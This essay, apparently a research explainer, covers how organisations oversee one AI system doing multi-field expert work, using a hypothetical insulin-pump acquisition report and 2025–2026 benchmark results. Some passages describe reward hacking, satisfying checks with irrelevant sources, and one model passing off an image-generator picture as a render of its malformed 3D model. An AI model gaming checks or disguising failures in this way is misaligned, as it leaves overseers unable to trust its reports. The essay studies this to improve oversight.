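# Overseeing a single AI system that does expert work in many fields at once

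## What does it mean to oversee one AI system that works in many fields?

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it produces and stepping in when the work is wrong or does harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity in which people assigned to the job monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, fixed criteria or the law call for it. They consider oversight effective only if it makes harms rarer or milder. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires that natural persons oversee high-risk AI systems.

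Oversight is easiest to arrange for a tool that does one job. Radiologists can oversee software that flags bleeding in head scans because they read head scans themselves. But people now give a single general-purpose model work that used to require a lawyer, an accountant, an engineer and a physician, and there may be nobody in the organization who can check all of the result.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, contrasts narrow tools with general-purpose systems. A narrow tool gives the human a score of known accuracy, and the human decides whether it makes sense in the wider situation. A general-purpose system does the analysis itself, so a reviewer has to redo the thinking or trust it. The paper concludes that one cannot coherently expect both saved labour and meaningful human judgement over the same work. That seems too strong, because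 some work takes much less effort to check than to do. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, notes that students can sometimes confirm a result they could not have produced, but adds that such easy checks tend to be missing where errors are hardest to see. The effort oversight takes therefore depends on what kinds of statement the work contains.

### An example, and the terms it needs

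Suppose an investment firm is thinking of buying a maker of insulin pumps and asks an AI system for a report on whether to go ahead. The report contains 80 checkable claims, 16 in each of five fields: clinical evidence, engineering, patent law, accounting and regulation. For example, it states how much dangerous low-blood-sugar episodes fell during a trial, the year the main patent expires, and whether a software update needs new approval. Two of the claims are wrong, but nobody at the firm knows how many are wrong or which ones.

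A *field* is an area of expertise with its own training and standards, as tax law and cardiology are. The pump report is *cross-field work*: one piece of work whose correctness depends on expert knowledge from several fields. Its parts lean on one another. The accounting part forecasts revenue up to the year the patent expires, and it takes that year from the patent part. If the year were wrong, an accountant who recalculated the forecast would still find every sum correct. (To keep the count clean, a claim counts as wrong only through its own fault, so a forecast that faithfully carries forward a wrong date is not a further error.)

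The *overseer* is the person or organisation that decides whether to accept the system's work, here the firm's investment committee. A *reviewer* is whoever examines the work for the overseer, such as a patent attorney the firm hires for an afternoon. An AI system in this role is an *AI reviewer*. One person can fill both roles, but it helps to keep them apart because a reviewer may see only one part of the report, while the committee must accept or reject the whole.

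A *claim* is a single statement, figure or step that someone can check by itself. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, taken from a source independent of the system being checked. An *error* is a claim that differs from ground truth, whether or not anyone notices. Ground truth is not always available. A reviewer can look up the expiry year in the patent office's register today, but can only judge the reasoning behind a prediction that the regulator will approve the company's next pump until the regulator decides. Counting claims also misses omissions. If the report never mentions a product recall, the recall is not among the 80 claims.

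*Gaming* means satisfying the check rather than the purpose of the task. If the committee accepts only figures that come with a source, a system can meet that rule by attaching a real document that does not contain the figure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so shuts off its own vision. Gaming is usually called *reward hacking* when a system learns it from a training reward or uses it to obtain one. Gaming does not always produce an error, since the figure with the irrelevant source may happen to be right.

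A *spot check* means examining a sample, perhaps ten of the 80 claims, and drawing a conclusion about the whole. An *exact check* is a test that software can run without judgement, such as recalculating a sum or verifying a formal proof. *Red-teaming* means deliberately searching for inputs or conditions under which a system fails. For example, a red team might plant a contradiction in the accounts it gives the system and see whether the system reports it. The findings are mostly about the system, and only indirectly about the particular report the committee is reviewing.

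### What changes when one system replaces a team

If the firm had commissioned the report from five specialists, the engineer might have read a draft of the clinical part and pointed out, without being asked, that the trial used an older pump. A single system writing all five parts has no colleague with separate knowledge to catch the mismatch. It may notice the mismatch itself, but nothing in the arrangement makes that likely. Teams have problems too. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists inconsistent terminology among the obstacles to collaboration across fields, and a single system may well carry the patent date into the forecast more accurately than two busy people would.

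The same weakness can also appear in every part. A system that tends to accept a company's own description of itself will do so with the trial data, the battery tests and the accounts alike. Some arithmetic shows what this does. Suppose that each of the five parts has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake. If five specialists err independently, all five parts are sound 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and two or more parts are bad only about 8% of the time. Now take the opposite extreme, one system whose mistakes all come from one shared weakness. Its report is entirely sound 90% of the time and bad in all five parts the other 10%. The average number of bad parts is the same, half a part per report. So shared weakness does not make a flawed report more likely, and in this example it makes one less likely. What it takes away is the sound part next to the bad one that might have given the mistake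 away. (It also has a use: an error in one part becomes a stronger reason to suspect the others.)

Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and the evidence on where is indirect. Errors that tend to occur together are *correlated errors*. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different developers, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes had since become known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated and 1 would mean they moved together perfectly. If models from three companies miss the same questions in the same direction, replacing one with another provides less independence than one would hope. But the study compared different models on the same question, while the pump report depends on how one model's errors in patent law correlate with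 its errors in accounting.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also raises a statistical objection. Agreement between models looks excessive only against some baseline, and the simplest baseline ignores how hard the questions are. If two models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always succeed, and each is right 60% of the time on the rest, still independently, agreement rises to 76% with no shared flaw. This matters for explaining why models agree, but it helps the committee less, because its second opinion will fail on the hard claims under either explanation.

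A single system also tends to write every part of a report in the same fluent, assured style. In a report by five people, the engineer may hedge where the attorney does not, and an experienced reader learns something from that. Asking the system to state its confidence helps only under certain conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches how often the system is right, from discrimination, which is whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the system put 97.5% on each of the 80 claims, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 78 of them are right, but its confidence would not help anyone find the two that are wrong.

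Finally, no single reviewer covers all of the system's work. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) expect AI systems to take on problems too technical or cross-disciplinary for any one person to verify. They also observe that specialists can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist can tell that a patient's illness is not cardiovascular without knowing what it is. For the pump report, this makes one specialist's rejection much more conclusive than her approval. A patent attorney who finds a wrong expiry date has shown that the report contains an error, but if she approves all 16 patent claims, there are still 64 other claims that she has not examined and probably could not.

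People seem to be least critical of an AI's work in the fields they know less well. Hayati and colleagues followed 15 researchers, each working across two areas, who used ChatGPT and its Deep Research mode for one to two weeks in 2025. Twelve reported high confidence in their main area, but only four did in their secondary one. They valued the AI most in their secondary area, where they were least equipped to verify its output, and were more critical of it in the area they knew. Hayati and colleagues call this an expertise paradox. The study is small, relies on interviews and logs, and did not measure how many errors anyone missed, so it shows where the researchers scrutinized the AI more closely but not the consequences of scrutinizing it less.

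### Can it, did it, and could anyone tell?

There are three separate questions about a system's work: whether it can do the work, whether it did so this time, and whether anyone could tell. It is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to all three.

Benchmark scores, which give a system's results on a fixed set of test tasks, are evidence of its ability. Suppose tests showed that a system is right on 97.5% of claims like those in the pump report. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 80 claims in a given report are right is 0.975⁸⁰, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of a report with no errors, the system would need to be right on about 99.87% of claims. A firm can thus have excellent evidence of a system's ability and still have a report that very probably contains a mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws a related distinction between capability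 and reliability. It takes four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering, including robustness (whether performance declines gracefully when conditions depart from the normal) and predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail). It argues that all four are independent of raw capability, so a more capable model still needs a separate test of its reliability.

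Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for catching errors: the error must be detectable, the overseer must be able to detect it, and an effective intervention must exist. The claims in the pump report differ widely on the first two. Anyone with a spreadsheet can find a wrong sum. A patent attorney can spot a misreading of what a patent covers, but hardly anyone else at the table can. A bad prediction of the regulator's decision may not be detectable by anyone yet.

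For this reason the committee's signature proves little by itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, treats human oversight as another stage of verification, whose own reliability someone has to establish. Otherwise, it warns, handing an unvalidated result to a human can merely make it look human-verified. The signature looks the same whether the pump report contains two errors or none. It becomes informative once someone knows how often these reviewers catch errors of this kind, for instance because the firm has planted some and counted how many the reviewers found.

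### Where scalable oversight comes from

Research on supervising systems that may know more than their supervisors is called *scalable oversight*. The term comes from Amodei and colleagues, and in 2016 it mainly concerned evaluators who could judge the work well but lacked the time. In their example, a cleaning robot should ideally satisfy a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the office in detail. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. These checks do not fully match what the user cares about, which leaves room for reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues proposed combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and learning when the quick ones are reliable.

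*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the focus from supervisors' limited time to their limited ability relative to the system. It defines the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". One of its examples, taken from an earlier proposal by Cotra, is whether people without clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical literature. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal that is outdated or debunked. The paper also turned Cotra's proposal into "sandwiching" experiments, in which the model's ability falls between that of lay people and that of experts.

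Later papers use the term "scalable oversight" in different senses. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses it more narrowly, to mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the broad sense, in which the evaluator may be a human or any other weaker judge.

The pump report fits both of the older definitions, depending on who reviews it. Most of its claims are within human expertise, and five specialists could check all 80 given enough days, so the committee's problem is largely the cost of their time. The accountant who has to review the report alone may lack the ability to check it, since the system may well know more than she does about 64 of the claims. The points where one field uses a figure from another may also fall outside every specialist's expertise.

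Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Their evidence comes from software, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, but the same reasoning applies to a firm that orders forty AI reports a week instead of one a year. They also found progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

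## How reliably do AI systems do expert work today?

How closely the investment committee needs to check an AI system's report depends on how often such work is wrong. Published test results vary widely, but they can all be accurate because the tests differ in what the systems had to do and in what counted as success. On GDPval, a set of office tasks from 44 occupations, experts have judged AI work at least as good as a human expert's on roughly 74% of tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects, the best system's success rate was 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. On two tests that a system passes only by getting everything right, the leading systems of 2026 passed between a quarter and a third of the time.

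### GDPval: comparison with one expert

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how well AI does economically valuable work. It covers the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the product the professional delivered, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

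Experts from the same occupation graded the work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. Each grader saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders looked at each attempt. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which graders judged the AI's work to be as good as the human's or better.

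Claude Opus 4.1, from the AI company Anthropic, came first on GDPval in 2025 with 47.6%. Later models reached roughly 74%. OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company announced on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on this test. OpenAI measured that gain on its own unpublished test, and the gain alone doesn't show whether the earlier model scored 40% or 85%.

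Winning a comparison is also different from being right. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 excelled at layout and other matters of appearance, whereas GPT-5 excelled at accuracy, and it was Claude that came first. They also tried a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files for mistakes and look at how the pages rendered. The prompt got rid of black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised the win rate by five points. Some of those five points may have come from better sums, but it seems likely that a good part came from better-looking pages. (The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.)

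### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 complete commissioned projects. Most were bought from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and their finished work. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. One client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model with photorealistic images. In another project, an architect's client supplies a scanned floor plan and site photographs and wants dimensioned drawings and renders of a new bathroom.

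Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work, at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of the AI's deliverables that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project but dropped it because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

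Mazeika and colleagues point out that the automation rate is also a win-or-tie rate. The gap between the two tests in autumn 2025, 47.6% on GDPval against 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, must therefore come from the projects and the explicit requirement that a client would accept the result, not from the comparison with a human. GDPval tasks come with their full context and mostly end in documents. Many Remote Labor Index projects require a 3D model, a video or a set of drawings that agree with one another, and the system has to operate specialised software to make them.

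The best score has risen very fast:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some sources give a slightly different July figure of 16.1%, including *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, and 16.1% was the success rate on those projects. Both organisations' pages give 15.8%, which is consistent with 38 successes in the full 240 projects.

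Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, reports the newest models' scores from the leaderboard of 10 November. Fable 5.2 led, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 17.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the ranking because it appeared a week later. The order of the runners-up means little. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart, 51 against 50, and with 240 projects such scores have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Fable 5.2's lead is far outside that margin.

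Some of the rise comes from changes to the set-up rather than better models. At launch, the organisers capped spending at $30 per project. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety's July update, reports a cap of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The systems also had up to 24 hours, a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, until it approved the draft or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety has not separated the effect of the models from the effect of the set-up, so a firm that buys the work should expect the July results only if it pays for a similar set-up.

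The Center has also said that the score doubles every three months. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, which is about four doublings. But as Welingelichte Kringen observes, a percentage cannot pass 100, so the score can double at most once more.

### Checklists, long projects and high-value fields

Other tests grade work against a rubric, a list of criteria that graders check one by one. The *full pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion.

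Agents' Last Exam covers 55 subfields of professional work and reports both a full pass rate and a mean score with partial credit. In June 2026 the best pass rate was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, a secondary source that deserves some caution. The same system's mean score was 42.8%. Another way of running GPT-5.5 had a higher mean score, 45.8%, but fully passed slightly fewer tasks, 23.0%. On the hardest of the three tiers, most systems passed no tasks. More recent results cover only partial credit. In November OpenAI reported a score for GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points above Fable 5.2's, but IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

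AA-Briefcase resembles the pump report more closely than the other tests do. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, built it from multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Models get a rubric score for the share of criteria their work meets, and an Elo rating, as in chess, based on head-to-head comparisons of their deliverables. The highest rubric score in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, is that model's own 66.1%, so even the best system listed there misses about a third of the criteria. Artificial Analysis also runs GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, where GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts in September and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%.

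APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and law. Its maker, Mercor, sells expert-written data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing where models still need training. Mercor's most useful recent finding for an overseer is that a model's performance can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time after its debut in June 2026, then re-released it under the same name with a new safety filter that passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. In Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*, the re-released model scored 54.8% on a companion test of software engineering, about ten points lower than in June, while its results on professional-services tasks had hardly changed.

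The newest of these tests is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because they expect AI to matter much more in some fields than in others. They left out government and real estate and commissioned 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering, from 14 specialised suppliers. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though they call it bad at software engineering.

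### How 74% and 23% can describe the same work

An AI system's win-or-tie rate against human experts can be much higher than its full pass rate. Suppose a hypothetical task has 20 requirements, and an AI system meets each of them 93% of the time and a human expert 90% of the time, all independently. If graders prefer whichever deliverable meets more requirements, the AI wins or ties in 74% of comparisons. But it meets all 20 requirements only 23% of the time (0.93²⁰), and the expert does so 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

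In this example, the AI is better than the professional it would replace, even though its full pass rate is only 23%. It wins or ties 74% of the time, but most of its winning deliverables contain a mistake, and some won only because the expert made more of them. If the committee is choosing between the AI and a specialist, it needs the win-or-tie rate. Once it has the report and wants to know whether to rely on it, the full pass rate is closer to what it needs, though a wrong patent date and a missing page number may both count as a failed requirement.

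By the same arithmetic, a small improvement on each requirement can greatly increase the full pass rate. If the AI's success on each requirement rose from 93% to 96%, a change too small to notice in a single report, its full pass rate would rise from 23% to 44%. A similar effect may explain the difference in results between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The share of criteria met on AA-Briefcase rose from 61.5% to 66.1%, while the score on the Remote Labor Index, where each project either passes or fails, more than doubled from 17.9% to 41.3%. This explanation is only plausible because the two tests contain different work, but it is a reason not to infer from a doubled score that the system makes half as many mistakes.

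An even stricter standard is getting the same task right every time. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five independent attempts. The questions are about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. The system's accuracy on a single attempt must lie between 62.5%, if it never got any of the other questions right, and 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. At the lower extreme, running the system again would not expose its errors, because it would fail the same questions every time, whereas at the upper extreme a second run would often give a different answer and so show the overseer that something needed checking.

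Partial credit can also give a system a high score for work that falls short of an employer's standard. The research institute Epoch AI tested current models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the rubric on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) concluded that none of the six models tested, including the two in its title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

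### One model, several levels of ability

Since the pump report draws on five fields, an average over many fields could hide exactly what the committee needs to know. The scores in Anthropic's table show how much the picture changes with the kind of work:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase, rubric | AA-Briefcase, Elo | AutomationBench (business workflows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 66.1% | 1785 | 51.4% |
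| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 61.2% | 1800 | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 61.5% | 1669 | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 52.0% | 1569 | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 61.8% | 1611 | 53.9% |

Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 but is slightly behind it in the AA-Briefcase comparisons, and Gemini 4 Carbon beats both on business workflows. No model is simply the most reliable. (Anthropic chose which tests to print, which is worth remembering since its own models look good on most of them.)

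A new version can also get worse at something. When GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, Artificial Analysis recorded gains on most of its tests but a drop of about 45 Elo points on its own version of GDPval. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis noted that Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so Astra may have stopped working sooner. A firm that had tested Sol on its office work and then upgraded because of the overall ranking would have lost a little quality without warning.

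Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* found that AI systems' early successes clustered in a few kinds of work, such as making sound effects, separating a voice from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, and looking up data. The systems did badly on projects with many files that had to fit together. For example, the design of a house changed between one 3D view and the next. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as the hours a human needed went up. It gives the example of transcribing music, which is quick for a professional but which models still could not do.

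The tests give only rough estimates for the fields in the pump report, though, because covering many fields on a limited budget leaves few tasks for each. GDPx has about 19 tasks per field, so a score of 50% in one field has a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. The published part of GDPval has five tasks per occupation. If the 122 tasks on the Agents' Last Exam leaderboard are spread evenly over its 55 subfields, each subfield has about two. These are too few tasks to show that a model is good at law and poor at engineering, unless the difference is very large.

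The same benchmark can be harder in one implementation than in another. GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's table and 69% on AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's implementation of the same benchmark. Comparing one model's score from Anthropic's table with another model's score from Artificial Analysis could therefore show a gap of nearly 28 points even if the models were equally capable.

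### What it means when experts disagree

All these scores depend on someone's judgement of what good work is. In GDPval, two human experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. An automatic grader trained by OpenAI agreed with the human experts 66% of the time.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because graders could agree 50% of the time by tossing coins. If every comparison has a right verdict, only two verdicts are possible and graders err independently, then two experts who agree 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71). On the same assumptions, an automatic grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. It would make about 25 mistakes per hundred comparisons, and an expert about 18. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the automatic grader a full substitute for experts.

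Mistakes of this size do limited harm to an overall score. They mostly cancel out over nearly 2,000 comparisons per AI model, although they pull the result towards 50%. In the same simple model, a system that deserved to win 87% of comparisons would score 74%. The mistakes matter much more when experts judge a single deliverable, because one expert's approval would be wrong about one time in six, and a majority of three would be wrong about one time in twelve.

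But it is doubtful that a right verdict exists. GDPval's graders also considered style, structure and relevance, and two competent accountants can reasonably prefer different memos. Neither is then wrong, and hiring more graders would not remove the disagreement. This is a reason to reserve "correct" for claims with a ground truth, like the year a patent expires, and to treat a verdict on a whole report as a preference that other experts may not share.

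Agreement on the Remote Labor Index looks much better, at 94.4%, with three evaluators and a majority vote. That figure dates from the launch, when almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, so the 94.4% is little evidence of whether evaluators agree on borderline work, of which there was hardly any in 2025. The best system's acceptance rate is now 41%. Random verdicts at that rate would agree only about 52% of the time, so a new measurement would be far more informative. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement because 230 of the 240 projects are private to keep developers from training on them. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, one of its benchmark reviews, carries the label "Not enough info".

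### Errors that are harder to see

In 2025, a client without expert knowledge could often tell that an AI system had failed just by opening the folder it delivered. Scale Labs sorted the failures of the early systems on the Remote Labor Index and found that 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as truncated videos or missing files, and 17.6% involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files.

The flaws in the July 2026 examples were harder to notice. Fable 5's engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, and only closer examination showed that the prongs holding the stone were crudely designed. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was untextured and malformed.

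The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and tuned it to match human evaluators on older models. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people accepted 8.3%. Apparently the new models' failures looked more like successes. Another possible explanation is that the newer systems had revised their work until an AI critic approved it, and work selected to pass one AI reviewer may well pass another. Either explanation raises a practical concern, because customers will also use systems that polish their work before anyone sees it.

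On AA-Briefcase, a system's work can be more convincing without meeting more of the criteria. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon meet almost the same share of the criteria, 61.2% and 61.8%, but Opus 5.5 is 189 Elo points ahead. On the usual scale, that means it would win about three quarters of their direct comparisons. The number of criteria met does not explain this lead, which might reflect something valuable, like better analysis that the rubric fails to capture. Presentation can also get worse while analysis improves. GPT-6 Astra was rated higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for analytical quality but lower for presentation, so a reviewer who judged by appearance would have preferred Sol's work despite its weaker analysis.

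Crude errors seem to be getting rarer. Artificial Analysis measures a hallucination rate, which is roughly how often a model that doesn't know the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. It fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations and have become harder to describe, though this is one experienced user's impression. An overseer would need to know how many errors a reviewer misses in the work of a weaker and a stronger model, and none of these tests measured that. If there are fewer errors but each takes a specialist to find, checking a report could take as much work as before, or more, even as the scores improve.

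### What the tests leave out

GDPval gives the system everything it needs in the request. Patwardhan and colleagues note that in real work it often takes effort to find out what the task is, and the models they tested performed worse when given less context. They also left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes work with direct client contact and work whose success shows only later, such as getting a website to rank higher in searches. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. An adviser on the purchase of a pump maker would spend much of her time on work that these benchmarks exclude. She would call the company's engineers and ask the committee what it was really worried about, and no one would find out whether her advice was good until years later.

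Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic effects. Benchmark designers tend to set the difficulty by what earlier models could do and to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. In February 2026 their colleague Anson Ho tried to hand his own job at Epoch AI over to AI. It failed all the tasks he gave it, though he expected that to change before the end of the decade. The later trials extended this to 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the context themselves, and Epoch's staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. Eleven tasks at one research institute cannot show how well AI would perform in a law firm or a hospital, but any organisation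 could run the same kind of test on its own work. For the committee, testing AI on a dozen of the firm's old reports, whose mistakes are now known, may be more informative than another leaderboard.

These benchmarks also do little to measure how well a system combines work from different fields. GDPval covers 44 occupations, but each task belongs to one of them, and an expert in that occupation grades it. APEX-Agents likewise has separate tasks in banking, consulting and law. A system can therefore do well in every field without anyone having tested whether it carries a patent date correctly into a revenue forecast, or notices that the trial used an older pump than the one for sale. AA-Briefcase comes closer because its tasks are linked, so an early mistake can spoil later work. However, its published scores are averages over whole projects and do not separate errors within one part from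 errors in what one part takes from another. The headline scores of these tests also do not show whether a model that fails at a project's accounting is more likely to fail at its legal work.

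## What must one system be able to do to stand in for several experts?

A committee that asks one AI system for the pump report, instead of hiring five specialists, assumes that the system has expert knowledge in every field the report uses and can combine those fields. It also assumes that the system will stay coherent over a long piece of work, give the same answer when asked again, and recognise where its knowledge ends. A specialist's training and licence are some evidence of these abilities within one field. For an AI system, someone has to test each ability separately, because a system can have one without the others.

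### Expert knowledge in every field

The obvious test is to give the system problems from each field, have specialists in that field grade the answers, and report each field's score separately. Current benchmarks have too few tasks per field to do this well (see the previous section).

Even a score for one field can hide large differences in ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents, working on their own, completed 79% of its researchers' tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. An outsider would probably call all three "AI engineering". Similarly, a system with a good score in "law" could know much more about contracts than about patents.

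The best-known attempt to describe such uneven profiles is by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard psychological theory of human abilities, they divide intelligence into ten parts worth 10 points each. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, scored 57:

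| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 7 |
| Hearing | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 |
| Vision | 4 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 |

These scores are from October 2025 and are too old to describe current models, but the objection to adding them up still holds. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 in total and still be badly impaired by a zero for storing memories. If an accountant tells such a system on Monday how the pump maker records warranty costs, it may get this wrong again on Thursday, however much accounting it knows.

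Developers can work around such weaknesses by putting all of the project's documents into the model's input, or by letting it search for facts it doesn't reliably remember. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them brittle. That seems a little harsh from a customer's point of view, since the committee needs a correct report and doesn't care how the system remembers things. But a workaround that copes with ten documents may fail with a thousand, so a test should resemble the real job in length and amount of material. Results can also depend heavily on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a software layer unavailable to rival developers, and 62.7% with a neutral layer.

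Even a perfect score on this definition would not qualify a system to replace the five specialists, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure what well-educated individuals can often do and leave out specialised professional know-how. They also test musical rhythm, which a system doesn't need to write an excellent pump report. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, adds that this definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters to the committee because a specialist earns part of her fee by raising problems that nobody asked about, and a test made of questions can't show whether a system would do the same.

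### Five parts that must all be right

Suppose the system passes these tests and gets each field's part of the report right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, it gets all five parts right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

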